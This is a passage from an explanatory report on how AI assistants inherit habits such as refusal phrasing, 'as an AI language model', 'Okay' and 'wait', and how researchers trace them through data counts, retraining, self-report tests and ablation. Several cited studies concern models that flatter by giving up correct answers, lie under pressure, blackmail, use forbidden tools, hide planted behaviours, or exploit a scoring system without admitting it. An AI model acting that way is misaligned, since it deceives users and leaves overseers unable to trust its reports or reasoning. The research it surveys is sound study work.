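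The manner of refusing could still be inherited. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and sometimes it said that it did not understand or could not help. Many of the newer base models' refusals read like a chat assistant's. The team also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals, and blocking it stopped nearly all refusals in Qwen and Gemma but not in LLaMA. This fits the idea that the newer models had absorbed an assistant's way of refusing. But LLaMA 1 was the only older model in the main comparison, and it sometimes repeated the request instead of answering, so its limited ability might explain the difference.

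Data filtering is another possible explanation. Google filtered Gemma 2's training data to reduce unsafe text. Suppose a collection contains 90 passages in which someone goes along with a harmful request and 10 in which someone refuses. If a filter removes 80 of the 90, refusals go from 10% of the passages to 50%, although none were added. A model trained on the remaining passages would refuse more often, even if an earlier assistant wrote none of them.

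Ordinary human refusals alone may be enough to explain why a base model refuses. People often write online that they are sorry but can't help, usually because they don't know the answer. The prompts also labelled the speaker as an assistant, and a base model trained on text about human assistants could reasonably predict that one would decline to help with a crime.

Some developers now put refusals into the prediction stage on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. The developers specified this behaviour, so a base model that learns to refuse from these dialogues has not inherited a convention, even if another model wrote them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models trained on text with added reflections on safety. Attempts to get harmful completions succeeded 1.01% of the time against models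 trained with the best version of this method, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary base model.

These later results confirm that the text in the prediction stage can shape refusals before any fine-tuning, but they don't show which text was responsible in Qwen or Gemma. To find out, someone would have to train two base models on the same web pages, with the chatbot answers removed for one of them, and compare how the two models refuse.

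### Counting assistant phrases in the training data

If a habit has fixed wording, a developer can count how often the words occur in the data for each stage of training. Šekrst did this for the phrases that chatbots use about themselves. She searched the Pile and Dolma, two large collections of text used in the prediction stage. The Pile dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, while Dolma includes some. She also searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples and the pairs of answers used in its preference training. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

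| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Fine-tuning examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" was over 9,000 times as common in the fine-tuning examples as in Dolma. The phrase in the last row is a useful control because people say they don't have time, and assistants rarely need to. It became less common in the later stages, while the other phrases became much more common.

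OLMo 2 picked up the chatbot disclaimer in fine-tuning, not from the web as Šekrst had expected. She gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main prediction stage, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" about 0.1%, much as in ordinary English. After fine-tuning, "feelings" had risen to 25%. The base model could already play a chatbot, but fine-tuning made this its normal way of speaking. Before that, 74% of the times it spoke as an AI were in answer to a prompt that began a story about one.

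The counts have limits. Dolma is only a stand-in for the data that OLMo 2 learned from. The preference counts include rejected answers as well as favoured ones, so they don't show whether this stage encouraged the phrase. The model was also small, with about a billion weights.

A more basic limit is that counting shows where a phrase entered but not who wrote it or why. Šekrst's claim that every sentence in a curated set of examples reflects a decision seems too strong. Somebody chose the collections of dialogues, but probably nobody approved each of the phrase's 1,737 occurrences in them. Developers may well have wanted assistants to deny having feelings without planning the exact wording, which could have come from older assistants' answers. In that case only the wording would be an inherited convention.

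The phrase is almost absent from Dolma, which makes it less likely that leaked chatbot text taught base models to refuse, at least those trained on similar data. The training data for Qwen and Gemma is not public, so outsiders cannot run the same count. Counting a phrase also would not help trace the habit of restating requests, because the wording changes each time.

### Changing the data and training again

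Counting examples of a habit in training data shows only that a model could have learned it there. To show that it did, researchers can change the data and retrain the model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this with the word "Okay".

Late in its prediction stage, the base version of Olmo 3 learned from step-by-step reasoning written by other models, and 83% of these passages began with "Okay". When the researchers made the model begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it solved 78% of a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 42% with no fixed opening. Longer answers don't fully explain the improvement, because some other openings produced answers twice as long but led to worse results than no fixed opening.

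The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the late training data and retrained the model from the same starting point, with the documents in the same order. Starting answers with "Chicken" had produced 2.4% accuracy with the original data. With the edited data, it produced 37.2%, and starting with "Okay" produced 38.3%. The word's effect therefore depended little on its meaning and came from the text around it in the training data.

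Removing "Okay" from the late training data made the model far less likely to choose the word by itself. After the full stop and blank line, the probability of "Okay" fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. But the word still improved the answers when the researchers supplied it. It had already done so before the late training stage, so the model must have learned some of the association earlier. The late training data was therefore the source of the model's tendency to say "Okay", but not the only source of the word's effect. The effect disappeared only when the researchers also made "Okay" the usual label for questions in short quizzes. The model then wrote a new question instead of answering the one it had, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

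Starting answers with "Okay" is probably the clearest real example so far of a useful inherited convention. Models picked up the habit from other models' writing, presumably without anyone choosing the word, and it makes right answers more likely. Checking partly explains why it helps. Wang and colleagues found phrases about checking the work in 97% of answers that began with "Okay", but in only 5% of those that began with "To". A developer who banned the word as filler might lose some of the checking too. The effect varies between models, and the researchers found no opening that helped Llama 3.1.

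The opening words also affected how often the base model refused harmful requests. The 48% average from 2024 may therefore depend partly on how the prompts led the models to begin their answers.

Retraining is expensive, and it requires the original data and a saved version of the model from before the suspected stage. It also works best when researchers know what to change. Blank and colleagues had no single word to search for when they looked for examples that might have taught the habit of giving up correct answers, and deleting the ones they suspected barely weakened the habit.

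### Telling inheritance from independent origin

Two assistants can share a habit without either having learned it from the other. They may have learned it from the same human text, or the same kind of reward may have taught it to each of them separately. How strongly a shared habit points to inheritance depends on how often unrelated models develop it:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned from the older model} \mid \text{habit})}{P(\text{did not} \mid \text{habit})} = \frac{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{did not})} \times \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{did not})}$$

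Suppose 90% of models trained on an older assistant's answers show a habit. If 60% of unrelated models also show it, finding the habit in a model multiplies by only 1.5 the odds that it was trained on that assistant's answers. If just 1% of unrelated models show it, the factor is 90.

Arbitrary details are therefore the best evidence of inheritance. Rawat and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual typographic characters more than other models do. They replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much less predictable the answers became to other models. The drop in predictability was at least 0.057 for four students of o1, and at most 0.037 for nine models that had probably not learned from it. It is hard to see why these characters would make the answers more predictable to a student unless it had copied them. The researchers treat this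 as a clue rather than proof, because they tested only 100 questions from a single set.

Useful habits are harder to trace because models can learn them independently. Reinforcement learning favours whatever helps a model succeed, so unrelated coding agents might all learn to run tests after editing a file. A developer may find it nearly impossible to prove that a model inherited such a habit, even if it is easy to prove that the model inherited an odd character.

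A company that suspects a competitor of copying its model can use its own records. *Poster* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the company gives an auditor the questions that the competitor had sent to its model. The auditor tests both models on these questions and calculates how surprising the result would be if the competitor had trained independently. This can show that one model learned from another, but not that a particular habit came with it. For a single habit, a developer can work through these checks:

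1. Look for the habit in comparable human text from before late 2022. If it is common there, both assistants could have learned it from people.
2. Test a base model from the same period, using the same prompt format for every model. If it shows the habit too, look for differences in wording or manner that might still be inherited.
3. Compare saved versions of the new model from before and after the older assistant's text entered its training. An increase at that point favours inheritance, while an increase during reinforcement learning suggests the reward.
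4. Run the reward signal on pairs of answers that differ only in the habit. If it prefers the answers with the habit, each model could have developed it separately.
5. Check whether the two assistants share arbitrary details, such as unusual characters or a fixed opening word, that unrelated models lack.
6. If the data is available, remove or alter the habit in the older assistant's examples and train again with the same starting point and reward. If the habit weakens or changes to match, the examples were at least part of its source.

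## What a model's own explanation of its behaviour is worth

Asking an assistant what habits it has and what they are for takes a few seconds, while retraining a model to trace one habit is expensive. Outsiders can ask without access to the training data, and the assistant might mention a habit that nobody had thought to look for.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour can mislead in two ways. The model may repeat what people say about AI assistants in general, or it may construct a plausible reason afterwards. Šekrst argues that a machine's statement is evidence for what it reports only if it is about that particular machine and the reported state helped to cause the statement. A general description of assistants is not about this machine in particular, and a reason constructed afterwards has no connection with whatever produced the behaviour.

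### Predictions about oneself and about assistants in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. The study used nine models from six companies and ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its nine evaluations covered demographic bias, giving up correct answers under pressure, factual knowledge, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

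For example, they measured how often each model gave up correct answers in different academic subjects, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the averages across all the evaluations.

| What the model saw | Its predictions about itself | Its predictions about AI assistants in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
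|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped predict the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not, since the other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the other models' average measured behaviour.

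Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. That picture could be correct about an inherited convention, such as restating requests, because many assistants may have the same convention. But if a model would claim to restate requests whether or not it did, its claim is no evidence that it does.

Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic assistant's. When asked what they would do, they often answered exactly zero, as if stating a policy. The bias may be smaller for restating requests, because that behaviour doesn't reflect badly on a model.

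These correlations measure whether a model can tell where a habit is stronger, which is harder than knowing that it has the habit. A model that gave in 20% of the time overall, and reported 20% for every subject, would score zero. Forcing models to choose between two situations worked better than asking them for rates, with a correlation of 0.22 from descriptions alone. The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

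Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions. The models became better at predicting their own bias towards answering "yes" on topics left out of the training. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93 in Llama 3.3 and from −0.17 to 0.72 in a DeepSeek model. But the training also changed how the models answered, most of all in Llama, so Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama was partly describing its behaviour before the training. Training an assistant to report its habits could therefore change them.

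The improvement was also narrow. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama to predict features of its next response, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but its average correlation on the broader self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model works out its next response while processing the prompt, so training can connect a report to that computation. The fact that a model restates 60% of requests describes a pattern across many responses, so no single computation contains it.

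### Habits that models can report

Models explain their own behaviour better in some experiments where researchers plant a tendency. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, including "Macbeth", who was choosing a flat. The researchers gave each shopper random preferences, such as how much ceiling height mattered compared with natural light, and never stated them in the training data.

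In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for each shopper. The correlation between these reports and the weights behind their actual choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports about half the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. However, the models were describing characters they had learned to imitate, which may be easier than describing their usual behaviour as assistants.

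In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found something similar with harmful behaviour. GPT-4.1 models that had become harmful after training on wrong trivia answers rated themselves as more harmful than the original model and versions given corrective training rated themselves.

Training can also produce a habit without the ability to describe it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports on a model that learned to avoid certain ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while its score for stating the constraint fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model failed only when asked to list its constraints, so asking about one particular habit may work better than asking an open question about all of them.

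In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give better reports of their own behaviour. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that made each copy describe its own. They tested the add-on on 56 new models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to disclose them. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified 59% of the behaviours using the add-on, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

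An inherited convention is harder for a model to report because it was there before anyone trained the add-on. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours. Models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviours were planted after the add-on was trained, but in 8% and 10% when they were already in the starting model. Direct questioning without the add-on had revealed neither behaviour, so the method could still help, but a developer would have to pick out the few correct answers.

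They could be difficult to pick out. Kutsyk and Zieliński (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, 2026) found that when this kind of add-on failed to report the real behaviour, it described a wrong one over 95% of the time. They instead trained a separate add-on for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. These add-ons detected all seven behaviours the researchers had planted and roughly halved the rate of invented ones.

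Their method compares the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning prompts with its activity on ordinary prompts. A habit that appears on both kinds of prompt, such as restating requests, could cancel out. For one behaviour with a similar problem, they instead used the model's activity on ordinary prompts from before fine-tuning. This might work for restating too, unless the earlier model already had the habit.

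Other experiments test whether models can report their current internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. These reports therefore depended on the internal state, although Lindsey warns that further details in the answers may be invented.

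Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of injected concepts in the probabilities that open models assigned to possible answers, even though the models usually denied noticing anything. These results show that some self-reports can be accurate, but an injected concept is very different from a habit learned in training, so they don't show that a model's account of its habits is reliable.

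### Reasons constructed afterwards

A model can give the right answer and a wrong account of how it got there. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

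Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding. An assistant could likewise learn an inherited convention and its explanation from different sources. It might copy the habit of restating requests from an older assistant's answers, and learn to explain that habit from unrelated text about good customer service.

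The researchers also gave Claude a hard maths problem with a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer, so the steps looked like the reason for an answer it had started from.

Explanations can still be useful for predicting what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If a is the share of correct predictions, the gain is

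$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, gives 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from unrelated models that had reached the same decision worked nearly as well, so most of the gain did not depend on the model explaining itself. A model's own explanations increased the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but they did so in all five model families.

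Some explanations made the predictions worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The first explanation alone could not have shown that the principle wasn't guiding the choice.

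### Knowing about a habit and knowing its function

These studies test whether a model can report what it does, or sometimes how it does it, but neither kind of report reveals what the habit is for. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on with a model that researchers had trained to exploit a scoring system's biases through 52 related habits. With the add-on, the model's reports identified 16 of the habits but never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores.

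The model has even less access to the function of restating requests, because that function is its effect on what users do next. A complete and truthful report of the computation behind the restatement would not include the bookings it saved, just as the Tukanoan woman gives a truthful reason for waiting that leaves out the cyanide.

The model may still guess the function correctly. Its training data contains plenty of advice about repeating instructions back to people, from which the model might infer that restating requests catches mistakes. But another model, or a person who had never used the assistant, could make the same guess.

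### Testing what the model says

A developer can treat the model's answers as hypotheses and look for evidence against them:

1. Ask about the habit in many separate conversations, with different wordings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary between runs, and that asking for one can worsen its performance on the task. The developer should therefore measure the habit in conversations that don't mention it.
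2. Ask the same questions about AI assistants in general, and put them to other models. If the answers are the same, treat them as general knowledge about assistants.
3. Ask the model to explain a habit that it does not have, such as ending every answer with a proverb. If it readily supplies a reason, its readiness to explain the real habit means little. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar control, crediting a model with detecting injected concepts only if it reports them more often when they are present than when they are absent.
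4. Turn each claim into a prediction, and decide in advance which result would refute it.

The table applies the last step to some answers that the invented company's assistant might give.

| The assistant's claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It restates most requests | Count restatements in a random sample of ordinary conversations | It restates fewer than half |
| It restates more often when a request is ambiguous | Use pairs of requests that differ only in whether the date is clear | The rate is no higher for the unclear requests |
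| Restating helps it choose the right action | Block the restatement and compare its first actions, before any user can correct them | It makes no more mistakes without the restatement |
| Restating lets users catch misreadings | Randomly hide the sentence from some users and compare their final bookings | Hiding it causes no more wrong bookings |

The tests need enough conversations to detect a difference that would matter, because a small sample could seem to refute a true claim. The last two tests also need to be separate, because the habit could fail one and pass the other. If the assistant chooses the right action just as often without restating the request, its explanation is wrong, but users may still rely on the restatement to catch its mistakes.

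## Testing what a behaviour does by taking it out

Ablation means removing or blocking one element of a system to see what changes, such as blocking an assistant's restatements to see whether it makes more mistakes. It can reveal a function that could not have been found by asking the developers or the model. It can also mislead, and researchers who blocked similar words in reasoning models have reached opposite conclusions.

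### Designing the test

Before starting, the developer should write down which outcomes count, such as wrong bookings, complaints and response times. Otherwise they can easily pick whichever measure happened to change. The developer then randomly assigns conversations to the normal assistant or to a version that can't restate requests. Everything else should stay the same, including the model's weights, its standing instructions, the maximum length of its answers, and the hardware and software that run it.

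Single words are easy to block, because researchers can set the probability of an unwanted word to zero whenever the model chooses its next token. The other probabilities then grow in proportion, so that they still add up to 1:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(\text{blocked})}$$

Because a restatement has no fixed wording to block, the developer could instead begin each answer with the first words of the next step. The assistant would then continue from there, after the point where it would have restated the request.

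Blocking any behaviour might make a model worse, even if the behaviour has no function. The test therefore needs a control group, in which the developer blocks something equally common, such as a polite opening phrase. Suppose 2% of bookings are wrong normally, 5% without the restatement and 3% without the polite phrase. If the phrase has no function, one point of the three-point increase without the restatement comes from the act of blocking, and the other two come from losing the restatement.

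### Why the answer can be wrong

A useless behaviour can look useful if blocking it pushes the model into text it would rarely write. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, examined the answers in which a small reasoning model wrote "wait" most often. The model had given the word an average probability of 0.88. If researchers block it at such a point, the probability of a continuation that had 0.03 rises to 0.03/0.12, or 0.25. The model then has to carry on from words it would hardly ever have chosen, and this alone could cause mistakes. If "wait" had a probability of only 0.2, the same continuation would rise to just under 0.04.

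A useful behaviour can look useless if another behaviour replaces it when it is removed. A model that can't write "wait" might write "let me double-check" and then make the same check, so its accuracy would stay the same even if the check was essential. The silly rules in the simulated groups raise a similar problem, since a group can drop any one of them without a noticeable difference, but not all of them.

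A useful behaviour also looks useless if nobody measures what it affects. Henrich's imaginary mother did a kind of ablation when she shortened the manioc processing, but she tested for bitterness, not cyanide.

### Blocking "wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. They often interrupt it with "Wait" or "Hmm", then check a step or try another approach.

In most models, "wait" is probably an inherited convention. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word in open models at different stages of training. Of 14 models fine-tuned on written reasoning from base models that hardly ever used the word, 13 adopted it. When developers applied only reinforcement learning to such base models, the word appeared in one of 18 cases, although accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 43 percentage points. In Olmo 3, "wait"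 became common late in the prediction stage, when the training data included reasoning written by other models. These comparisons are observational, because the models also differed in other ways. There is less evidence about "hmm", but it did not replace "wait" in the models trained only with reinforcement learning.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need these words. Their method, NoWait, blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check", while the models solved problems from two American maths competitions, AMC and the harder AIME. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after blocking, and how much shorter the output became.

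| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (30% shorter) | 73.3 → 71.3 (16% shorter) | 66.7 → 68.0 (31% shorter) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 90.0 → 96.0 (28% shorter) | 70.0 → 69.3 (26% shorter) | 59.3 → 62.7 (23% shorter) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (13% shorter) | 81.3 → 83.3 (16% shorter) | 66.7 → 64.4 (14% shorter) |

The output became substantially shorter, and accuracy barely changed. Most of the changes on AIME are too small to mean much. An AIME year has 30 problems and the researchers ran each test five times, so QwQ's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to two more correct answers out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from the length limit, since an answer that reached it counted as wrong. Accuracy fell more clearly on questions about images, where Moonshot's Kimi-VL did worse on all four tests. On one of them, its accuracy fell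 from 34.8% to 27.5% while its output became 60% shorter.

The experiment had no control group that blocked equally common words. The list of blocked words also included words such as "now", "any" and "other", which have many uses besides introducing a check, so the results can't show what "wait" does by itself. The models also kept checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in both of the original equations. Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that explicit self-reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning, but their results support the narrower claim that large models can do well in maths competitions without these particular words.

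Even that claim didn't hold for three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason through distillation. When the researchers blocked the words in these models, accuracy fell by over 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. They attribute this to distillation, since a model that learns to reason by copying another may depend on the exact form of what it copied. But the three models were also smaller than the ones in the table, which could explain the difference. Whether a model inherited such words doesn't distinguish the two groups, because Kou and colleagues also list QwQ-32B and the model from which Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-plus among those fine-tuned on written reasoning.

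### Why other experiments disagree

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, came to the opposite conclusion. They looked for the points in a solution where the model's internal activity carried the most information about the correct answer, and often found the words "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" there. Blocking such words made several distilled models considerably worse at maths, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens made little difference.

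This experiment had a control, but it may not have been a fair one. A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, most of which rarely appear in a maths solution. If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, blocking them would have interfered with the model much less often than blocking "So" did. Unlike NoWait, the experiment also blocked "So" and "Therefore", which introduce conclusions.

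The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. Ding and colleagues blocked "wait", "hmm", "but", "okay" and four similar expressions in a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights. On 500 maths problems that are mostly easier than AIME, the model's accuracy stayed about the same at every level of difficulty, and its answers were around 1,000 tokens shorter. The researchers attributed 86% of its failures before the change, and 37% afterwards, to excessive reflection or running out of space. Since the total number of failures hardly changed, other kinds of failure must have become more common. Blocking the expressions may therefore have prevented some failures and caused a similar number of others.

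Ding and colleagues also found twice as many of these words in the model's wrong answers as in its right ones. That is weak evidence that the words do harm, because a hard problem could cause both the hesitation and the mistake. They have better evidence that the words can cause their own repetition. When they inserted a single "wait" into answers that had none, the model became about 100 times as likely to write the word over the next 20 tokens.

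The results are mixed partly because models use "wait" in more than one way. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked how likely a model was to give its final answer at each point in its reasoning, and found that this probability often jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new idea or a correction, while after it the model is usually rechecking an answer it has already reached. Banning the word removes both uses, so the average effect depends on how often each occurs in the task.

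Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only the unnecessary uses of "wait". They noticed that models tended to give the word a lower probability before merely confirming something they had already got right than before other kinds of reflection, so they blocked it only where its probability was low. This made output 8.4% to 18.7% shorter in five models, with nearly the same accuracy. The reduction is smaller than NoWait's, but blocking an unlikely word disturbs the model much less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably blocks some useful reflections too, but say that other words can still start the reflections the model needs.

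The word may also be a symptom of something that has already happened inside the model. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, identified a small set of internal features, active just before "wait", that make the word more or less likely. If these features also prepare the model to reconsider, blocking the word could leave most of the reconsidering intact, which would explain why Qwen3-32B kept checking its solutions. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) warns that NoWait's ban can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy, although the paper is promoting a rival method. That method lets the model write "Wait" and uses the word as a cue to test whether the model has reasoned enough.

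None of these experiments measured whether the words help a reader. Kou and colleagues gave models partly finished solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. In a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning, the word appeared after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one. A person or a monitoring program could use it to find possible errors. Removing "wait" might therefore make a model harder to supervise, even if the model still solved as many problems. The word's value as a warning also varies between versions of a model, since the base version of Olmo 3 wrote it after only 47.1% of the errors.

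### Reasoning that people can't read

Some reasoning models write text that makes no sense to people. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* gives the example "parted disclaim marinade", from an OpenAI model whose final answer was clear. If such text helps the model reach the answer, it is useful in a way that nobody can explain.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave reasoning models difficult science questions and had GPT-4o score how hard their reasoning was to read. DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.30, and some of its reasoning was gibberish. Accuracy fell by 53% when models had to use only the legible parts of their reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts helped the models answer correctly.

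The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and rarely seen anything like this. R1's weights are public, so anyone can run it, and if a hosting company sets it up badly, it can produce random-looking strings of words. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three answers to each, but used the hosting company Novita instead of Targon.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
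|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gibberish disappeared in the rerun, where no answer scored above 5 for illegibility. The rise in correct answers is small enough to be chance, but the fall in incorrect ones is less likely to be. That fall was largest on the questions where Targon's version had been least legible, with 78% of answers incorrect on Targon and 48% on Novita. Choosing the questions by Targon's least legible answers probably exaggerates the gap. Even so, the results fit a faulty set-up at Targon much better than the idea that gibberish helped R1. Both companies apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision can't explain the difference.

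Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He said he should have compared the model's abilities across hosting companies before drawing conclusions. But he pointed out that illegible reasoning could be worse than legible reasoning and still be better than no reasoning. The rerun compares illegible reasoning with legible reasoning, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model lost the illegible text and got nothing in its place. The rerun's author agreed that this was a separate question.

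The claim that R1 often reasons illegibly does not hold up. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a separate attempt to reproduce it, also used Novita and found no gibberish from R1 either. It did reproduce the high illegibility scores for QwQ, the model Jose used for the ablation, so the rerun of R1 does not undermine the 53% result.

That result has other problems. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and GPT-4o tended to score these passages as highly illegible, although another model judged that almost all of them made sense in context. GPT-4o also gave higher illegibility scores when QwQ backtracked or seemed confused, with phrases such as "Wait, maybe I messed up". Some of the "illegible" text that the ablation removed may therefore have been ordinary reasoning in Chinese, or the kind of checking that Qian and colleagues consider essential. The ablation also cut off QwQ's reasoning where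 it started to become illegible, which would remove any legible reasoning that came later. A fair control would cut legible reasoning at the same point, to measure how much accuracy the model loses just from reasoning less.

Jose had also generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and found little overall relationship between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. Legible reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others. It is therefore still unknown whether illegible text helps any model. OpenAI's models do produce strange phrases, but outsiders can't test the effect of removing them because OpenAI keeps the full reasoning private.

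There is no good evidence that models inherited illegible reasoning. R1's gibberish seems to have come from a hosting fault rather than the model itself. Kou and colleagues cite a finding that hard-to-read terms in OpenAI's o3 became more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training encouraged them directly. Nobody appears to have traced where QwQ's habit of switching languages came from.

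### Which part of an example helps a student

Researchers can also remove something from the training examples instead of blocking it in a finished model. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this to find out what a student model gains from a teacher model's written reasoning. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on 4,618 correct maths solutions by an early version of QwQ, then repeated the training with damaged copies of the solutions. Some copies had wrong content but kept the order of the steps, while others had sensible steps in an illogical order. The table gives the average accuracy on four maths tests.

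| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Undamaged solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
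| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

The student kept most of its improvement when the numbers were wrong or the reflective words were missing, but lost all of it when the steps no longer followed from one another. Deleting steps also shortened the examples, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. But replacing them with steps from other solutions kept the length about the same and lowered accuracy even more, so length is not the main explanation.

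Small differences in the table mean little. Removing 20% of the reflective words lowered accuracy to 62.3%, while removing 50% left it at 65.9%, so chance must account for a few points either way. The student also needed some correct content as well as structure, since it was almost useless when every digit was scrambled. The task may matter too. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment by Subbarao Kambhampati's group in which replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task.

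In Li and colleagues' experiment, the student learned both the structure and the words from QwQ's solutions. The researchers wanted the student to learn step-by-step reasoning, so the structure is not an inherited convention. The habit of writing "wait" is more likely to be one, and removing it from the examples lowered the student's score by at most a few points.

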